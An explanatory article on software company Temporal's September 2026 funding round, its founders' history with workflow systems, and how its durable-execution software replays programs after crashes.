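# Temporal's $550 million funding round at a $12.55 billion valuation

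## What does Temporal make, and where did it come from?

In September 2026 Temporal, an American software company, raised $550 million at a valuation of $12.55 billion. It makes open-source software that lets a program resume where it stopped after a crash, a power cut or a lost connection. It makes money by running part of that software for customers, who are programmers and their employers. When it announced the round, Temporal wrote that a year earlier most of them had wanted help with payments, fulfilling orders and signing up new users. Now they ask to run AI agents that work for days, weeks or months.

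### An order that stops halfway

When someone buys a lamp from an online shop, the shop's software must charge the buyer's card, reserve a lamp in the warehouse and send a confirmation email. In most modern systems, a separate service does each job on its own machines, and some of these services belong to other companies. Another program, the order handler, calls them in turn.

Suppose the machine running the order handler loses power just after the card charge goes through. The payment company has the money, but the warehouse has set nothing aside and the buyer has no email. The handler has lost the payment reference and its place in the code, which were both in memory. If the shop restarts the handler from its first line, the buyer pays twice, but otherwise nobody will ship the lamp the buyer has paid for. Engineers call this partial failure. Some steps of a job have taken effect, others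 have not, and the program that was keeping track of them is no longer running.

Within a single database, transactions have long solved this problem by making a group of changes take effect together or not at all. But no transaction can cover a card company, a warehouse and an email provider. As a Manning textbook explains, running two all-or-nothing steps in sequence does not make the whole sequence all-or-nothing. So if the lamp turns out to be out of stock, the shop has to refund the charge, and the refund can also fail. Real orders also involve many more than three steps. In *Amazon Simple Workflow*, AWS's launch post for an early product in this field, Jeff Barr recalled hearing that a single Amazon order passed through at least 40 states before it was complete.

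Engineers usually guard against this by writing their own code to record each order's progress. After each step, the handler writes a row to a database ("card charged, reference 1234") so that another copy of the program can look up how far the order got. It passes work to the warehouse through a queue, a stored list of messages that survives if either side goes down. More code retries a request when a service fails to answer, waiting longer after each attempt and eventually giving up. Engineers also add a program that searches the table every few minutes for stalled orders, such as one that has sat at "card charged" for an hour.

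Each piece is simple, but together they are hard to follow. In a podcast interview that Temporal transcribed, its founders, Maxim Fateev and Samar Abbas, said that once a single call can take ten hours, a tidy function breaks up into some 50 callbacks (functions that run when a message arrives), plus queues and tables. They said that when an order goes missing, it is hard to find where. Amazon's engineers had the same complaint years earlier. All Things Distributed's *Expanding the Cloud* (2012) called this code "plumbing" that has nothing to do with the business and makes an application hard to maintain.

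The amount of effort this takes is less certain. In *A Journey*, Abbas said it took 80% of engineers' time when they built on raw queues and databases at Uber, but he did not explain how he arrived at the figure. *The definitive guide to Durable Execution* (Wheeler, 2025), a Temporal publication, cites the computer scientist Flaviu Cristian's observation that code for handling failures often makes up more than two-thirds of a production system, but Cristian was writing before cloud computing. Both figures come through Temporal, which sells a product meant to reduce this work, so they suggest that the burden is heavy but do not reliably measure it.

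### Durable execution

Temporal's solution is called durable execution. It saves a program's progress so that the program can resume after a crash without starting again. Wheeler illustrates it with a job of five steps, A to E. The program finishes A and B but crashes before completing C. A second process takes over with every variable restored, including the results of A and B, and finishes C. Then the hardware fails during D, and a third process on another machine finishes the job. The developer doesn't have to write code to handle these failures.

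In Temporal, the lamp order is a short piece of ordinary code that charges the customer, reserves the lamp and sends it. The code that sets the sequence of steps is called a workflow, and each step that interacts with outside systems is called an activity. Temporal's server records what each activity returns. After a crash, a new process reruns the workflow code and uses that record to rebuild the workflow's state. The queues, progress table and timers are now part of Temporal instead of the shop's own code.

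Durable execution also makes it easier to write programs that wait. Wheeler's example is a program that emails a new customer after pauses of 1, 7, 30, 60, 90 and 180 days, a little over a year in all. Engineers wouldn't normally trust a program to stay up that long, so they would build a scheduler and a database around it. With durable execution, they can write the program as a loop containing a "sleep" instruction.

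According to Temporal's current documentation, the software retries temporary faults such as network outages until they clear, but someone has to intervene when there is a bug or bad data, after which the workflow continues from its saved position. If the shop wants to refund buyers when the lamp is out of stock, a developer still has to write the refund code, and durable execution only ensures that a crash does not stop that code from finishing.

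### Why long agent runs meet the same problem

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next. A tool call is the model's request to run a function or use an outside service, for example to send an email or search a database. An agent that arranges a business trip might search for flights, hold a seat, ask a manager for approval, wait two days for the answer and then pay. Each of these steps, and each request to the model between them, relies on a system that can fail. If the agent's process fails after holding the seat, the situation is the same as in the lamp example.

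The difference is the number of steps. Suppose something interrupts one step in a thousand, independently of the others. A three-step order then finishes without interruption 99.7% of the time. A thousand-step run does so only about 37% of the time, and a crash near the end loses hours of work and all the model calls already paid for. Abbas, who has an obvious interest in saying so, made the same point in a statement quoted in *Software reliability specialist Temporal valued at $12.55B in $550M round* (Deutscher, 2026), saying that "every additional step creates another place to fail".

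Not every agent needs this. A chatbot that answers in four seconds can start over if it fails. In the podcast interview with Fateev, well before the agent boom, Abbas offered a sensible test, which is whether the application holds state that must outlive a single request and its response. Coding agents that work through long sessions pass this test, and GeekWire reports that Replit, a coding company, uses Temporal to coordinate them. The same article reports that OpenAI uses Temporal for image generation, so "AI demand" for Temporal includes jobs that need reliable steps but are not necessarily agents.

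### The free software and the paid service

Temporal's software has two main parts, the server and the workers. The server and a database together form what the company calls the Temporal Service. The server stores a record of each workflow, keeps the timers and hands out work, but it never runs the customer's code, which runs in the workers. Each worker is a process that contains the customer's workflows and activities and a Temporal library for the programming language they are written in. It fetches tasks from the server, runs them and reports the results.

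A customer can run everything, including the server, without paying Temporal. In Temporal Cloud, the paid service, Temporal runs the server and its database. The customer runs the workers either way. In an interview that Temporal transcribed, Fateev compares this to renting a database, where the provider looks after the database and nobody expects it to host the application as well. Customers may rent the machines for their workers from another company, and Temporal's *Automated migration* lists set-ups for running workers on Amazon's and Google's on-demand computing services.

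This division matters for security because the code that charges the card stays on the customer's side, normally along with the passwords it needs. Customers can also encrypt their data before it leaves their systems. *Building resilient Workflows* (Imkin, 2025) explains that someone who broke into the server could not read the encrypted data.

Temporal says its software is under the MIT licence, with some of the language libraries under Apache 2.0. Both licences let anyone use, change and resell the code with few conditions. Fateev told SE Radio that the Java library is under Apache 2.0 because it grew out of a framework he had written at Amazon. Temporal Cloud, the paid service, runs the same server as the free distribution, and Temporal says an application can move between self-hosting and the cloud service without changes to its code.

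So customers of Temporal Cloud are paying Temporal to run the server for them. The case for paying is that a busy cluster is hard to run well. Fateev recalled a user who misconfigured the database under a self-hosted server, corrupted production data and moved the whole workload to Temporal Cloud within an hour. The server's openness also makes it easier to leave Temporal Cloud, since a dissatisfied customer can run the server in-house and rivals can sell hosting of their own. Replacing Temporal altogether is harder, because the application's workflows depend on Temporal's libraries wherever the server runs.

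### Amazon, Microsoft and Uber

Fateev and Abbas had built versions of this system for years before they founded a company. Fateev joined Amazon in 2002, when its engineers were splitting one very large program into separate services. He told SE Radio that relinking the old program took 45 minutes on a fast desktop machine. The new services sent each other messages through queues, and Fateev was technical lead for the messaging system. He came to think that queues were excellent for keeping a system running, because one slow service doesn't hold up the others, but a poor way to design software, because the logic for handling an order ends up scattered across every service involved.

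His team's answer was an orchestrator, a system that keeps the sequence of steps in one place. Amazon went through three versions and released the third to the public in February 2012 as the Simple Workflow Service, or SWF. Abbas had joined the team in 2010 and worked on the public release. The AWS launch post describes much of the structure Temporal later used. A program called the decider chose the next step, and workers carried it out. Customers could run both anywhere, and both contacted Amazon's service for work. The service kept a durable history that the decider consulted before choosing each step. Nordstrom, an engineer who worked with Fateev at Amazon and had tried to build a workflow framework there himself, credits him with the critical insight of making the decision logic deterministic, so that the same history always leads to the same commands.

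SWF worked at scale but never became popular. Fateev said on the podcast Software Engineering Daily (2023) that most people don't use it because it wasn't very pleasant for developers.

Abbas worked on that weakness at Microsoft, where he joined a team responsible for messaging in the Azure cloud and saw developers struggling with the same problems as at Amazon. At an internal hackathon, he and a colleague, Affan Dar, built what became the Durable Task Framework. Microsoft had recently added a feature called async/await to its C# language, which lets a function pause at one line until a result arrives before continuing. Java had no equivalent when the SWF team needed one. Abbas found that C# let developers write a long-running process as a plain sequence of instructions. Microsoft already had several workflow projects, and according to Fateev, Abbas could not get his turned into a full cloud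 service, so he released it as open source. Teams within Microsoft adopted it anyway, and the company now uses it to power Durable Functions, a commercial Azure product.

The two men met again in 2015, when they joined Uber's Seattle office within a month of each other. They first built a messaging system there, saw engineers add the usual retry and timer code on top of it, and then started Cadence. Its basic ideas came from SWF and the Durable Task Framework, but the underlying software was new. Cadence let engineers write workflows as ordinary Go code, and one central team ran it as a shared service for the rest of Uber. By the founders' count, it had more than 100 uses within the company after three years. They also say one team ended an outage of several days by rewriting its system on Cadence in one day.

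Uber made Cadence open source in 2017 (Uber, 2019). Fateev had pushed for this because he had seen good internal tools at Amazon decline once a similar public project caught up with them. HashiCorp, Coinbase, DoorDash and others adopted Cadence, and investors began asking the pair why they hadn't started a company. They left Uber because many firms would only use such a system if someone else hosted it, and Uber was never going to sell hosting.

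They left in 2019 and founded Temporal that October, starting from a copy of Cadence's code, which they were free to take and develop separately. Cadence had run at Uber for years under a promise never to break existing users' programs, which had stopped its developers from fixing old mistakes. That promise did not apply to the copy, so they spent about a year making incompatible changes before the first production release. One change replaced a communication protocol specific to Uber that did not support standard encryption, a serious problem for a service that outside users would reach over the internet.

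Accounts of the split differ a little. Fateev said that most of the original team had come with him, while the Uber engineers behind Cadence (2021) wrote of "some of the original Cadence team members". After Temporal announced that it would no longer support Cadence, those engineers promised to keep developing it, and they did. Cadence, Temporal's direct ancestor, is still free for anyone to use. In 2025 it moved to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a neutral home for open-source projects, and Demirkaya (2025), in *Cadence Joins CNCF (Cloud Native Computing Foundation)*, counted more than 150 companies in its ecosystem.

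Fateev was Temporal's first chief executive and Abbas its chief technology officer. They swapped jobs in 2024. Abbas (2025) wrote in *A letter from Samar* that the change suited their strengths, since Fateev was passionate about the product and Abbas wanted to take on the company's long-term direction and its staff.

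## What was agreed in the September 2026 funding round?

Temporal announced its $550 million Series E round on 14 September 2026, and Deutscher reported the same day that the deal had closed. Start-ups letter their main funding rounds in order, and investors in each round usually buy newly issued shares from the company.

Temporal wrote that it would spend the money on expanding its operations worldwide, on its core software, and on reliability and security work that large customers keep asking for. Its staff had doubled in a year to 570 people. The company did not say how it would divide the money. Its aims are much like those of its earlier rounds. In March 2025 it promised more spending on sales, Temporal Cloud and features for AI, and in February 2026 it said it would invest in the open-source software and expand the cloud service.

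### The investors

Accounts differ on who led the round. Temporal wrote that Lightspeed, an American venture capital firm, co-led it with Wellington Management, Tiger Global and the growth equity business of Goldman Sachs Alternatives. In *Temporal raises $550m to keep AI agents from breaking*, Dina (2026) named Lightspeed as the leader and the other three as co-leads, and linked to a Reuters story that called the round "Lightspeed-led". Deutscher wrote that Lightspeed and Wellington led the round and that Goldman Sachs and Tiger Global joined them. T. Rowe Price and SV Angel also took part, and existing investors Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, Index, GIC, Sapphire Ventures and Amplify invested again.

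Temporal's list of co-leads is probably correct, since the company was a party to the deal. But "co-lead" is partly a courtesy title, and Temporal did not say how much each firm invested. Everyone agrees that Lightspeed led the round.

The lead investor normally negotiates the price, and the others decide whether to accept it. Lightspeed's *Announcing our Investment in Temporal* (2026) confirms that the firm had bought shares in the Series D seven months earlier, and Tiger Global had led the Series C in 2025. A high price in September made the shares both firms already held look more valuable, although they also had to pay that price for the new ones. Wellington and Goldman Sachs are not among the investors Temporal named in its 2025 deals or in the Series D. If they were new to the company, they had no earlier stake to mark up, so their agreement is better evidence that outsiders found the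 price acceptable.

### Pre-money and post-money

A company's pre-money valuation is what investors think it is worth before their money arrives, and its post-money valuation is that figure plus the new money.

Temporal probably sold about 4.4% of the company for $550 million, at a pre-money valuation of $12 billion and a post-money valuation of $12.55 billion. For a smaller example with the same proportions, suppose a company has 1,200 shares and its investors agree to pay $10 a share, which gives a pre-money valuation of $12,000. The company then sells 55 new shares for $550. It now has 1,255 shares and a post-money valuation of $12,550, and the new investors own 55 of the 1,255 shares, or about 4.4%.

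The $12.55 billion valuation is probably post-money, meaning that it includes the $550 million raised, but Temporal did not specify. The month before, *Temporal in talks to raise $500mn at a $12bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was discussing a round of about $500 million at a valuation of $12 billion or more before the new money. Adding the $550 million it eventually raised to $12 billion gives exactly $12.55 billion.

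The $12.55 billion valuation probably includes the $550 million raised, but this is an inference. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, it warned that the terms could change, and its figure of $12 billion "or more" leaves room for a pre-money valuation of $12.55 billion. But if the valuation were pre-money, it would be an odd coincidence for it to exceed $12 billion by exactly the amount raised. Bloomberg's *Temporal in Talks to Double Valuation to $5 Billion as AI Booms* (2026) also correctly named the price and lead investor of the previous round in January, a month before Temporal announced them. Temporal explicitly gave its Series C valuation as a post-money figure, so doing the same here would be consistent.

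Whether $12.55 billion is the pre-money or post-money valuation hardly affects the size of the new investors' stake. If it were pre-money, the post-money valuation would be $13.1 billion and the stake would be 4.2% instead of 4.4%. The distinction matters more for comparing the final deal with the August reports. Dina wrote in September that both the amount and the valuation were larger than expected. If the $12.55 billion is post-money, only the amount grew, by about $50 million, and investors paid the lowest price Bloomberg had mentioned.

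Issuing new shares also reduces existing shareholders' percentage stakes, which investors call dilution. On the terms above, someone who owned 10% of Temporal before the round would own about 9.6% afterwards. That stake would still be worth $1.2 billion on paper, because the company now has another $550 million in cash.

The $12.55 billion valuation is a paper value, calculated by applying the price of the newest shares to every share in the company. Investors in rounds like this usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company closes or sells for a low price. Employees usually hold ordinary shares or options to buy them, which are worth less. Temporal did not publish the rights attached to the Series E shares, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the valuation reflects that protection.

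### How the valuation grew

Temporal's $12.55 billion valuation is most striking when compared with its earlier valuations. The 2022 figures in this table come from a Reuters report, *Temporal Technologies raises $146 million at $1.7 billion valuation* (Biswas, 2025), and the others come from Temporal's announcements.

| Date | Deal | Amount | Valuation | Change since the previous deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
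| February 2022 | Funding round | $100 million | Just over $1.5 billion | – |
| March 2025 | Series C | $146 million | $1.72 billion | Under 15% in three years |
| October 2025 | Sale of existing shares | $105 million | $2.5 billion | 45% in six months |
| February 2026 | Series D | $300 million | $5 billion | 100% in four and a half months |
| September 2026 | Series E | $550 million | $12.55 billion | 151% in seven months |

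Biswas called the March 2025 valuation "almost flat". It had risen by at most $220 million since early 2022, and $146 million of that was cash investors had just put in. If the 2022 figure was also post-money, investors valued the existing business at about $1.57 billion in 2025, roughly 5% more than three years earlier. Yet Temporal reported that its revenue had grown 4.4-fold in the 18 months before the Series C. The most likely explanation is that investors in early 2022, at the end of a boom in start-up prices, paid in advance for several years of growth.

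Temporal's valuation rose 7.3-fold in less than 18 months, from March 2025 to September 2026. The last increase was the largest, but it also took longer than the one before. On average, the valuation grew by about 6% a month from March to October 2025, 16% a month from then until February 2026, and 14% a month from February to September. Growth therefore sped up sharply with the Series D, and the Series E roughly continued that pace.

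Part of the rise is new money, since every dollar a company raises adds a dollar to its post-money valuation, so the share price rose less than the valuation. If the $5 billion valuation in February was also post-money, a Series D share gained about 140% by September, compared with 151% for the valuation. A Series C share rose to about 6.6 times its original price, compared with 7.3 times for the valuation. These estimates ignore any shares Temporal has issued to staff in the meantime, which would lower them a little.

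The rising valuation let Temporal raise more money while selling less of the company. Assuming again that the valuations are post-money, it sold 8.5% of itself for $146 million in March 2025, 6% for $300 million in February 2026 and 4.4% for $550 million in September. Together, the two 2026 rounds diluted earlier shareholders by about 10%.

The table omits some of Temporal's earlier funding. When Temporal announced the Series C, it put its total funding at $350 million, which is $104 million more than the first two rows add up to. Some of the difference came from the Series A that Sequoia led in 2020. The Series D and Series E bring the total to about $1.2 billion, roughly 70% of which Temporal raised in 2026. That total excludes the $105 million from October 2025, because Temporal never received it.

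### Selling existing shares

The October 2025 deal was a secondary sale, in which shareholders sell shares they already own to new or existing investors, as GeekWire explained in its report on the deal. In a primary sale, the company issues new shares and keeps the money. If an early employee of the imaginary company above sells 55 of the original 1,200 shares for $550 in a secondary sale, the employee gets the $550. The company still has 1,200 shares and the same amount of cash, so its pre-money and post-money valuations are the same.

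Temporal (2025) described its sale as a tender offer, in which investors offer to buy shares at a set price and eligible shareholders choose whether to accept. GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, led the buyers, and Tiger Global and Index joined it. At a valuation of $2.5 billion, $105 million is equal to about 4.2% of the company. Abbas said the offer let "long-tenured teammates realize some of the value they've created".

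Companies arrange these sales because start-up employees often take part of their pay in shares that they can't sell on a stock exchange. Someone who joined Temporal in 2020 might have held valuable shares but not had enough cash to buy a house. A tender offer gives employees some cash without requiring them to leave or the company to go public.

In *Temporal raises secondary funding, reaching $2.5B valuation*, a post on Temporal's blog, Hughes (2025) wrote that the deal gave the company "more runway". Runway is the time a start-up has before its cash runs out, and selling existing shares doesn't extend it. Hughes also suggested that the deal would help Temporal build a better team. This is more plausible, since people may be more willing to join or stay if they have seen colleagues sell their shares.

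Some companies combine the two kinds of sale. Bloomberg's *Vercel Notches $9.3 Billion Valuation in Latest AI Megaround* (2025) reported that Vercel, which makes tools for building web and AI applications, was raising $300 million while letting early backers and employees sell about $300 million of their own shares. Investors could spend about $600 million on Vercel shares, of which the company would receive about half.

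Temporal did not mention any sale by existing shareholders when it announced the Series E, and its plans for spending the money suggest that most or all of it went to the company. If some of the $550 million did buy existing shares, Temporal received less than the full amount and issued fewer new shares, so earlier shareholders were diluted less.

### The Oso team

On 6 October 2026, three weeks after the round, the New York start-up Oso announced that most of its team was joining Temporal to build authorization for AI agents. Authorization software, which Oso made, decides what each user or program may do. Oso also announced that a company called Tiny had bought its main product, Oso Cloud. Tiny said it would keep the product running. Cook (2026), in *Fast-growing Temporal hires team from NYC startup Oso*, linked the hires to Temporal's expansion into security after the funding round.

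Oso's team had spent much of the year working on how much access an agent should have. In March, Oso and the security company Cyera published an analysis of 3.6 billion permissions belonging to 2.4 million workers, and found that 96% of the permissions went unused. A person who never opens the payroll system does little harm by having access to it, but an agent working with that person's permissions might use that access. Oso was selling a remedy for this problem, so it had a reason to stress it. In April, it proposed narrowing an agent's permissions during a task, based on what the agent has already done. Temporal's server already records each workflow's steps, and those records could supply much of the information needed to do this.

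## How does the software resume a program after a crash?

Temporal recovers a crashed workflow by running its code again with the server's record of finished steps. According to Temporal's introduction to workflows, the code starts from the beginning rather than from a restored snapshot of memory.

### Task queues

The server passes work to workers through task queues, which are named lists of jobs. One worker can handle both workflow tasks, which run workflow code, and activity tasks, which each run one activity.

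In its training slides, Temporal recommends at least two workers for each queue, so that one can take over if the other crashes. The server creates a queue whenever someone uses a new queue name, so if a developer misspells a name, the order waits in a queue that no worker checks, and nobody gets an error message.

To start an order, the shop's website sends the server the order details and an ID, which might contain the order number. Only one open run can have a given ID, so accidentally sending the same order twice doesn't leave two runs open at once.

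### A pizza order

Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Go SDK* follows a pizza order through a workflow of about 40 lines, written in the programming language Go. The code does six things:

1. It adds up the price of the pizzas.
2. It runs an activity that measures the distance to the customer.
3. It stops with an error if the customer wants delivery and lives more than 25 kilometres away.
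4. It waits 30 minutes.
5. It runs an activity that sends the bill.
6. It returns the confirmation of the bill.

Only the two activities, the wait and the final return involve the server. Each produces a command, a request from the worker to the server such as "schedule this activity" or "start a 30-minute timer". The worker adds up the price and checks the distance in its own memory, and the server has no record of either.

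When the workflow code reaches the line that needs the distance, it pauses instead of measuring the distance itself, and the worker sends the server a command to schedule the activity. The server adds an event to the order's event history, recording the scheduled activity and the address, and puts an activity task in the queue. A worker, perhaps the same one, takes the task, measures the distance and reports 15 kilometres. The server records the result as another event and queues a new workflow task, and the workflow code continues from the line where it paused. The event history is in a database, so it also survives a server crash.

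A workflow therefore runs in short bursts. In each workflow task, the worker runs the code until it has to wait for something, then sends the server any commands the code has produced. There may be several commands because a workflow can, for example, start three unrelated activities at once and wait for all of them.

### The crash and the replay

In the training slides, the worker crashes just after the 30-minute wait. The shop has measured the distance but has not sent the bill. The event history then contains 14 events:

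| No. | Event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | WorkflowExecutionStarted | The order arrived, with the customer's details and the pizzas |
| 2–4 | WorkflowTaskScheduled, Started, Completed | A worker ran the code as far as the distance measurement |
| 5 | ActivityTaskScheduled | The server queued the distance measurement |
| 6 | ActivityTaskStarted | A worker began measuring |
| 7 | ActivityTaskCompleted | The worker reported a distance of 15 |
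| 8–10 | WorkflowTaskScheduled, Started, Completed | A worker ran the code as far as the wait |
| 11 | TimerStarted | The 30-minute wait began |
| 12 | TimerFired | The wait ended |
| 13–14 | WorkflowTaskScheduled, Started | A worker took the next workflow task and then crashed |

The server can't detect the crash directly, so it relies on a time limit for the workflow task, 10 seconds by default. When the limit expires, the server records a timeout as event 15 and queues a new workflow task, which a second worker takes.

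The second worker has never handled this order. It asks the server for the event history and runs the workflow code from the first line, using the order details in event 1. This is replay, and it goes as follows:

- The code adds up the price again. This takes almost no time and gives the same total, because the pizzas are the same.
- The code reaches the distance measurement and produces a command to schedule it. The worker finds the matching event in the history, so it does not send the command. It takes the 15 from event 7 and puts it in the distance variable.
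- The code checks the distance, finds that 15 is below the limit of 25 and carries on, as it did the first time.
- The code reaches the wait. The history shows that the timer has already fired, so the code moves straight on instead of waiting another half hour.
- The code reaches the bill and produces a command to schedule that activity. The history contains no matching event, so replay is over, and the worker sends the command to the server.

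From here the order continues normally. A finished order of this kind has 22 events, and the crash adds three: the timeout, and the scheduling and start of the replacement workflow task. The bill goes out a little over 10 seconds late.

Most workflow tasks don't need a full replay, because workers keep recent runs in memory. A sample log in Temporal's *Develop code that durably executes* shows the server putting a run's second workflow task in a "sticky" queue that belongs to one worker. If that worker still has the run in memory, it can continue from the line where the code paused.

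### Why workflow code must be deterministic

Replay works only if the code produces the same commands in the same order the second time. Temporal calls workflow code deterministic if it always does this when given the same input.

The documentation's counterexample is a workflow that produces a daily sales report. It imports the sales data, picks a random number from 0 to 99, waits four hours if the number is 50 or more, and then runs the report. On the first run, the number is 84, so the code starts a timer and the server records it. Then the worker crashes. During replay, the number is 14, so the code skips the wait and requests the report immediately. But the next command in the history started the timer. The worker can't match the two commands, so it can't determine how far the first run got, and the replay fails.

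By default, the server treats this mismatch as a temporary fault and tries the workflow task again. According to Temporal, the wait between attempts grows to at most 10 minutes, and the attempts continue indefinitely unless a developer has set a time limit for the whole run. This leaves time for someone to correct the code and restart the workers, after which the run continues.

In the sales report example, the run would probably recover without help, because each attempt picks a new number and half of the possible numbers lead back to the timer. This makes the bug harder to find, since it appears only when a worker replays the run, and only some of the time. If an edited line of code caused the mismatch, every attempt would fail in the same way until someone intervened.

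Workflow code can break replay if it generates random numbers, reads the clock, contacts another service directly or loops over a collection whose order can change. In each case, the fix is to make sure replay gets the same value as the first run. Anything that contacts the outside world, including a call to a language model, belongs in an activity, whose result Temporal records in the history.

The programming language determines how much of the rest developers have to remember. In TypeScript, Temporal runs workflow code in a sandbox that replaces the usual functions for time and randomness. The clock function returns the time at which the current workflow task first ran, even during a replay. The random function starts from a value tied to the run, so it produces the same numbers in every replay. The Go and Java libraries have no such sandbox. A Go developer must use Temporal's sleep function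 instead of Go's own, while the Python version of the pizza order in Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* uses Python's ordinary one. For short jobs such as generating a unique ID, the Go, Java and PHP libraries can also run a snippet of code once and store its result in the history.

These restrictions apply only to workflow code, not to activities. But workflow code looks like any other code, and a new developer can easily add a line that reads the clock. The line causes no problems until the next replay, which may be weeks later.

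### Changing the code while orders are open

A correct edit to a workflow can cause the same mismatch. Suppose the pizza shop adds an activity before the distance measurement to check whether the oven is free. If a worker with the new code replays an order that began under the old code, the new code's first command is to check the oven, but the first command in the history is to measure the distance. The shop could avoid this by waiting an hour for its open orders to finish before changing the code, but that isn't practical for a company whose workflows each manage a customer's subscription for years.

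The older solution is patching, in which developers keep both versions in the code. Runs that began before the change take the old branch, and newer runs take the new one. Chavis (2026) wrote in *Announcing GA for Worker Versioning and Public Preview for Upgrade on Continue-as-New* that because workflows can run for years, patches pile up and make the code hard to follow.

That post announced that an alternative, Worker Versioning, was ready for general use. Each set of workers has a version label, and developers choose how each type of workflow treats new versions. A pinned run stays on workers with the version it started on, so an edit can't break it. An auto-upgrade run moves to the new version and still needs patches. Temporal's *Worker Versioning* recommends pinning for orders that finish in minutes, and auto-upgrade for a billing process that lasts days and is likely to span several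 new versions.

Pinning saves developers work but creates more for whoever operates the workers. The customer has to keep workers running the old version until the last run pinned to that version finishes. That is easy when runs take an hour, but a company that releases new code every week and has runs lasting a year could have about 50 versions active at once.

Developers can also test an edit before releasing it by downloading the event histories of real runs and replaying them against the new code. A failed replay reveals a mismatch before it affects a customer's order. The test can miss mismatches, though, because an unusual order may take a path that none of the downloaded histories cover.

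A Temporal tutorial shows what can happen without these precautions. A research agent has finished three steps and spent a few dollars on model calls when someone releases new code, and the run stops with a mismatch. The tutorial resolves this with a reset, which ends the run and starts another with the history copied up to a chosen point. Any later steps are lost, and the customer pays for them again. The tutorial is meant to promote Worker Versioning, and it makes the damage look harder to avoid than it is. The Go walkthrough explains that a developer can also correct the code and restart the workers, and the run then continues with its history intact.

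### Timeouts and heartbeats

Activities need their own protection, because they depend on networks and on other companies' services. The server can't see a worker crash during an activity either. Temporal's *Detecting Activity failures* describes four time limits that developers can set:

| Time limit | What it covers | If the developer doesn't set it |
|---|---|---|
| Start-to-close | One attempt at the activity | The server uses the schedule-to-close limit |
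| Schedule-to-close | The whole activity, including every retry | No limit |
| Schedule-to-start | The time a task spends in the queue | No limit |
| Heartbeat | The gap between two progress messages | The server does not check for progress messages |

Developers must set at least one of the first two, and Temporal strongly recommends start-to-close. In the pizza order, that timeout is five seconds for both activities. If a worker crashes while sending the bill, the server waits until the five seconds are up and then queues another attempt.

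This works less well for long activities. The developer swyx, in *The 4 Types of Activity timeouts in Temporal*, gives the example of an activity that takes anywhere from five minutes to five hours. Its start-to-close limit has to be more than five hours, or the server would time out attempts that are merely slow. But then if a worker crashes in the first minute, the server does nothing for five hours.

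Temporal solves this problem with heartbeats, short messages that a running activity sends to the server to confirm it is still making progress. If the heartbeat limit is 30 seconds and no message arrives in that time, the server queues another attempt, even if hours remain on the start-to-close limit. A heartbeat can also include the activity's progress, such as how many lines of a file it has read, so the next attempt can start from there. To reduce traffic, Temporal's library doesn't send every heartbeat. With a 30-second limit, it sends one about every 24 seconds, so a crash can lose up to 24 seconds of recorded progress.

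A timeout doesn't stop the old attempt. If the worker was only slow, its code keeps running, and a second attempt can start elsewhere before the first has finished. The server ignores a result that arrives late, but it can't undo anything the late attempt did outside Temporal, so a customer may pay twice. Temporal's introduction to workflows says that an activity runs once and the server records its result. The server does record only one result, but the activity may have been attempted several times.

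### Retries

If an activity fails or times out, Temporal retries it by default. It waits one second before the first retry and doubles the wait each time, up to 100 seconds. There is no limit on the number of attempts.

This retry schedule works well for outages. If the billing service is down for an hour and every attempt fails immediately, Temporal makes about 42 attempts in that time. The bill goes out within 100 seconds of the service coming back, without anyone at the shop having to do anything.

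The default works much less well for permanent errors. If the customer's card number is invalid, every attempt will fail, and Temporal will keep making about 860 a day. Developers can mark errors like this as not worth retrying. They can also cap the number of attempts, though Temporal generally recommends limiting the total time instead. When an activity fails for good, the workflow code receives the error and can cancel the order or try something else.

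Endless retries are also easy to miss. Temporal's *Events and Event History* explains that while an activity is running or retrying, the history shows only that the server has scheduled it. The server adds the activity's start to the history when the activity ends. To find out that the bill is on its 300th attempt, a developer has to request the activity's current status from the server. Temporal's *Error Handling & Retry Patterns* recommends automatic alerts for long-running retries. Without them, an order with an invalid card can look much like one waiting for a slow service.

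### Waits of days and the limits on history

The server runs the timers, so they keep running if a worker crashes. In the training slides' example, a workflow starts a 10-second timer and its worker crashes after three seconds. If the worker restarts within the next seven seconds, the workflow continues on time. If it restarts five minutes later, the timer has already fired and the workflow continues immediately.

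The same holds for a wait of a month, which adds no more events to the history than a wait of 30 minutes. Temporal's *System limits* gives the maximum timer length in Temporal Cloud as 100 years, and a workflow can stay open for any length of time. A workflow can also wait for a message from outside, such as a manager's approval, which the server adds to the history as an event.

Each activity in a sequence adds six events to a run's history, three for the activity and three for the workflow task that follows it. The server logs a warning when the history passes 10,240 events or 10 MB and terminates the run when it passes 51,200 events or 50 MB. At six events per activity, the server logs its first warning after about 1,700 activities and terminates the run after about 8,500.

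Programs often reach the size limit first. A single input or result can be as large as 2 MB, and 25 of that size fill the history. For 8,500 activities to fit in 50 MB, each can add only about 6 KB on average, roughly two or three pages of plain text. Temporal Cloud customers can't change these limits. Users who run their own server can raise them, but a longer history takes longer to replay.

Temporal's *Workflow Execution limits* also lists a default maximum of 2,000 unfinished activities at a time in each run, though Temporal recommends no more than 500. The number of runs is unlimited, so a company can divide a very large job among many workflows.

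### Starting a fresh history

A workflow that needs more room in its history can use Continue-as-New, which closes the current run and starts another run of the same workflow with an empty history. A workflow that bills a subscriber every month might do this once a year.

The new run doesn't inherit the old one's variables, so the developer has to decide what data it needs, such as the customer's number and the date of the last payment, and pass that as its input. The input is subject to the same 2 MB limit as any other. Each time a worker starts a workflow task, the server records the history's current size and whether it is time to continue in a new run, so developers don't have to count events themselves.

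Continuing as new is also a good time to change the code, since an empty history contains no old commands to match. Temporal's *Upgrade on Continue-as-New* explains that pinned runs keep their old version by default when they continue as new, but developers can choose to switch them to the latest one. A subscription could then last for years without patches, and the company would need to keep old workers only until each run next continues as new. The option is in public preview, so it may change.

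Some workflows can't use Continue-as-New. Temporal's example is a compliance audit that lasts for months and needs its full history in one place. Temporal Cloud keeps the history of a closed run for 30 days by default and 90 at most, so a company that needs older records has to save them elsewhere.

### Delay and stored data

Recording every step takes time. After an ordinary program measures the distance, it moves on to the next line. In Temporal, the worker reports the distance to the server, which saves it and queues a workflow task. A worker collects that task, runs a few lines of code and sends back a command, which the server also saves. If the command is to run another activity, a worker then has to collect the task for that activity.

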